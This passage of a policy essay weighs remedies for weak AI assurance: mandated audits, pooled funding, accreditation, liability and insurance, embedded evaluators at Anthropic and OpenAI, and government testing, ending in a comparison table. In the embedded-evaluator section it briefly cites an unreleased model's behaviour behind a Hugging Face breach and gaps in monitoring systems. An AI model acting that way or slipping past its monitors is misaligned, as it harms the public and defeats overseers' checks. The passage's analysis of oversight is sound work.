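Better enforcement would produce more audits but not necessarily better ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect, and whether they examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. Employers can therefore choose an auditor who does as little as possible.

The EU has gone further for general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is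 reasonable given how few specialists exist, but a developer that would rather not have an outside test has little reason to search hard. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will apply the rules.

Two American state laws regulate frontier AI developers, but neither appears to require an outside assessment. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks. According to GLACIS, a compliance vendor, New York's RAISE Act sets safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million and takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its own proposal goes beyond both laws by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would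 publish a review.

Compulsory testing is still a proposal at the federal level. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included risk assessments, testing and auditing among five principles for a future law.

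Compulsory assessment can protect large companies from competition, because it costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a developer at New York's $500 million threshold, but 20% for a start-up earning $5 million. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem but also exempt small companies with dangerous models. Critics are also wary of rules the industry proposes for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race.

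A sudden mandate can lower the quality of assessments. In the earlier example, rigorous firms cover their costs only if they make up at least 58% of assessors, because customers can't tell them from cursory ones. Suppose there are 60 rigorous firms and 20 cursory ones, and a new law attracts 40 more firms, all of them cursory because it takes years to train good assessors. The rigorous share falls from 75% to 50%, and the rigorous firms start losing money. A law that covered the riskiest systems first would allow time to train more good assessors.

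### Pooling the money and assigning the assessor

Someone other than the developer has to choose and pay the assessor, so that the developer can't reward leniency. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that top companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would buy about ten deep audits at $1 million each, the starting price given by Brundage and colleagues.

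Under this plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and choose who examines whom. It would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. That would be quick, because the forum already brings the developers together, but it would give the industry a lot of influence over the fund's first rules.

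If a fund is voluntary, a company that gets a harsh report can stop paying, and one that never joins benefits from the public's greater trust in AI without contributing. A compulsory levy, like the one that supports the American accounting board, would prevent both.

The fund could also choose the assessor at random. If five qualified assessors share six developers this way, each can expect 1.2 engagements a year no matter how harsh its reports are. The fees at stake, F in the earlier formula, fall to about zero, so even a small chance of exposure gives an assessor reason to be honest. This works only if developers can't veto the choice and assessors can't sell them other services. It also works less well in narrow specialities. If only two organisations can test for biological risks, a developer knows the same one will soon assess it again.

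The trial in Gujarat is the best evidence for this kind of remedy, though it tested several changes at once. British financial regulators use a milder version. They can order a bank to pay for a review by a "skilled person", and may approve the bank's choice of reviewer or appoint one themselves. This doesn't require a permanent fund, and the regulator sees the report.

Assessors paid from a pooled fund have an incentive to please whoever runs it. If the fund becomes the only large buyer, an assessor with an unusual method may have to persuade a single committee or go out of business. The fund also doesn't by itself give assessors access to a developer's records, and a developer may share less with an assessor it did not choose.

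A levy could pay for new tests as well. If five developers each contributed $30 million a year and the fund set aside a tenth for research, that would provide $15 million annually, roughly the total size of Britain's £11 million innovation fund. Because all the developers would pay, none could wait for a rival to fund a test that everyone will use.

### Accrediting the people who do the work

Britain has chosen to develop a profession of AI assessors before certifying AI products or accrediting every kind of assessment firm. The government asked the consortium it announced in 2025 to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. One advantage of this approach is that people who know how to design a fair experiment can apply that skill to next year's models, whereas certifying a product requires a stable standard.

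Oversight of assurers by professional bodies is meant to help customers who want rigour but can't recognise it. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that these bodies regularly test their members' competence, keep a public register, investigate complaints and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases. It also suggests that member agreements give the professional body access to client information. Without that access, it would have to judge a member's work from the finished report, which may not show which tests the member skipped.

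*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public audit oversight board that would accredit auditors of AI systems, much as America's accounting board registers and inspects the auditors of listed companies. The board could inspect assessors' files and test whether they can find faults planted in models, instead of only checking that they have filled in the right forms. The planted faults would need to change often, or assessment firms would train their staff to find those particular faults.

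Licensing in other occupations gives reason for caution. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who didn't. Part of the difference may reflect better work, but licences also keep competitors out. A voluntary register does less damage because customers can still hire somebody who isn't on it. The risk grows if a government makes membership compulsory and lets established firms write the entry requirements, since a small research group with unusual technical skills might fail a test designed for auditors of management systems.

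Accreditation also leaves the client in charge of hiring, so a company that only wants a certificate can still look for an accommodating assessor. The auditors in Gujarat had official approval and still reported dishonestly.

### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for the harm their faults cause gives them more reason to look for those faults, even if they want only a certificate, which accreditation cannot do. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. People injured by defective AI will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless, and courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data. An applicant who loses a job because hiring software was biased will need to use discrimination law instead.

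Insurance could turn a rare, large liability into an annual premium that depends on how well a company has checked its system. In the earlier example, one system in twenty had a fault that would cause £4 million of harm. A rigorous assessor found 75% of these faults, and a cursory one found 15%. Suppose the company is liable for all of the harm, and the insurer charges the expected loss plus a quarter of that loss to cover its own costs. The amounts are in thousands of pounds.

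| | No assessment | Cursory | Rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 200 | 170 | 50 |
| Premium | 250 | 212.5 | 62.5 |
| Cost of the assessment | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Total cost to the company | 250 | 232.5 | 162.5 |

Even if the company cares only about money, it saves the most by choosing the rigorous assessor, provided the insurer knows which assessors are rigorous. If the insurer gives every certificate the same discount, the company saves 80 by hiring the cursory firm. The savings also depend on how much of the harm the company is legally liable for. If it is liable for only a tenth, the premium without an assessment is 25, and even a cursory assessment costs more than it saves.

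Insurers could learn about assessors' quality faster than any customer. In the example, 50 of 1,000 insured systems have a serious fault, and rigorous assessors would miss about 12 of these faults while cursory ones would miss about 42. A single company would rarely see this difference, but an insurer could see it in its claims, provided the faults caused losses soon enough and someone could trace the losses to the faults.

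AI insurers do not have such a record yet. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance "is not a ready-made lever" for promoting assurance, because it needs many of the things that assurance lacks. To price a policy, an insurer needs sound tests of how risky a system is and competent people to run them. The group expects insurance and assurance to strengthen each other over time, but says that insurance will mainly address legal liability and doesn't suit every kind of AI risk. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI could cause losses in many countries at once, which makes it harder to insure than cars. One fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and an insurer can't spread those losses across its customers as easily as it can spread losses from unrelated accidents.

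AIUC-1 is an early attempt to connect insurance with testing standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote this standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society, and it requires repeated technical testing as well as document review. Like the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, a company that pays for failures has reason to want honest testing. That motive weakens if other insurers carry most of the loss, because the start-up could then gain from certifying more customers while paying little for its mistakes. Public claims data don't yet show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

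Other insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion can increase demand for assurance, because a company that must pay its own losses has more reason to prevent them. But a start-up with £500,000 that causes £4 million of harm can pay for at most an eighth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect. Compulsory insurance would make up for this only if insurers were willing to sell it.

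Suing the assessor is another option, but its record so far is poor. Courts in France and Germany reached opposite conclusions about the certifier in the breast implant scandal, and making American rating agencies easier to sue did not clearly improve their ratings. An assessor with thirty staff could not cover the losses from a major AI accident, so the threat of lawsuits might drive careful firms out of the work. Partnership on AI recommends that assessors carry professional indemnity insurance, but only once the insurance market is mature enough to offer it.

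### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. In November, Amodei added the idea to the outline for a federal law. An embedded evaluator could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff, unlike an outside tester who has a few weeks before a launch.

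Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is the most direct remedy for poor access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also come from the company's own use of a model before release, or from gaps in the systems that monitor it. Apollo has a commercial interest in this remedy because it sells this kind of expertise, but its point about timing holds, since the breach involved an unreleased model.

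The drawback is that the evaluator becomes more dependent on the company. An assessment protects the public only if the assessor finds a fault and also reports it, so its value depends on

chance of finding the fault × chance of reporting it.

Suppose an outside tester finds 30% of serious faults and reports 95% of those, so the public hears about 28.5%. If an embedded evaluator finds 75%, the public hears about more faults as long as the evaluator reports more than 38% of them. Access can therefore be worth some loss of independence. But this comparison leaves out the effect of unreported faults. A clean report may be more misleading when it comes from someone who appears to have seen everything than when it comes from an outsider. On the other hand, a fault that the evaluator reports only to management may still get fixed.

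Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

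On the day of that announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control, to take no payment that depends on their findings, and to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail the last condition because it uses Anthropic's products and sells services around them. It is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but this business gives it reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

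In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, which has no such business. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it is also working with SecureBio and holding early discussions with other organisations. The first results of METR's access appear in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding suggests that METR was not simply trying to please its host.

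Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that the redactions mattered, and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The arrangement gives METR far more information than an outside tester would have, but it leaves an information gap between METR and the public, which has to decide whether to trust METR.

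OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each covering a particular set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This rule prevents the publication of gossip, but it also limits one of the main advantages of working on site.

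Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an audit.

Critics also doubt the independence of nonprofits that take no fees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Staff move among all of these. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's AEF-1 standard doesn't cover recent jobs at AI companies,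 past consulting work or pending job offers, and that it can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

These links are evidence of a possible bias, though neither article identifies an evaluation that was wrong because of them. But the appearance of independence matters more than usual when the public can't see the evidence behind an evaluation. A ban on hiring former employees of AI companies would deprive evaluators of a lot of expertise, since few other employers teach people how frontier models work. Disclosing pending job offers and requiring a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have examined would sacrifice less expertise.

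Nuclear regulation combines access with more independence. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants full-time. They work for the commission, which charges the plants fees and limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. A plant can't end an inspector's access because of a harsh report. Amodei's outline would move AI in this direction if the law gave evaluators a right of entry and took control over their selection and pay away from developers. If the law only required developers to have embedded evaluators, and let developers choose them and set the terms, evaluators would still depend on developers for future access.

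Even a well-informed and independent evaluator may have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute in public. This would make it harder for a company to ignore the findings, although it could still do so unless a regulator had the power to act on them.

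### Testing by government

A government laboratory doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, and it can keep dangerous findings secret more easily than a small nonprofit can. But it may still need the companies' cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal agency, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. How well the requirement worked would therefore depend on the agency's staff and tools. The framework relies on private assessors for other checks, but the institute suggests that government-run assessment could be faster than building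 a private industry from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers.

A rough calculation suggests that government testing is practical for a few very capable models, but that the much larger market for ordinary software will probably still need private assessors. If five frontier developers each release four models a year, and testing each model takes ten people six weeks, the work comes to 1,200 person-weeks. If each person works about 45 weeks a year, a government laboratory would need about 27 testers, plus people to design new tests. Examining 5,000 hiring and lending tools as well, at four person-weeks each, would require more than 440 additional testers.

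The choice of risks also limits public testing as a remedy. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Even excellent testing for cyberattack and weapons risks may not help a passer-by whom facial recognition software misidentifies.

Governments have their own reasons to be lenient with AI companies, since they want the companies' investment and often buy their products. The FAA's treatment of Boeing showed that an agency can give in to a company that doesn't pay it. A laboratory would be better protected from such pressure if it had a guaranteed budget, a duty to publish what it safely can and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss. It would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, and raising pay enough to do so may be politically difficult.

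### Remedies against failures

The judgements in the table assume that governments and companies carry out each remedy competently. The last two rows add secure enclaves and research grants for comparison.

| Remedy | Poor access | Rigour hard to recognise | Payment bias | Harm to others | Too little research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory assessment | Only with a right of access | No, and a sudden rise in demand can make it worse | No | Partly, if someone enforces the duty | Indirectly, through more sales |
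| Pooled levy and assigned assessors | No | Partly, if the fund chooses well | Yes | Little | Yes, if the fund sets money aside |
| Accreditation and an oversight board | Little | Yes, if it tests assessors in practice | Little | No | Little |
| Liability for developers and deployers | Little | No | Little | Yes, where courts can trace and price the harm | Indirectly |
| Insurance | Partly, as a condition of cover | Yes, once insurers have enough claims data | Partly | Mainly where the company is legally liable | Possibly |
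| Embedded evaluators | Yes | No | No, and dependence can make it worse | Partly, if they can publish or alert a regulator | Partly, by showing what to test |
| Government testing | Partly, unless it has legal powers | Partly, as a source of trusted results | Yes | Partly, within its chosen risks | Yes, for its own tests |
| Secure enclaves | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Research grants | No | No | No | No | Yes |
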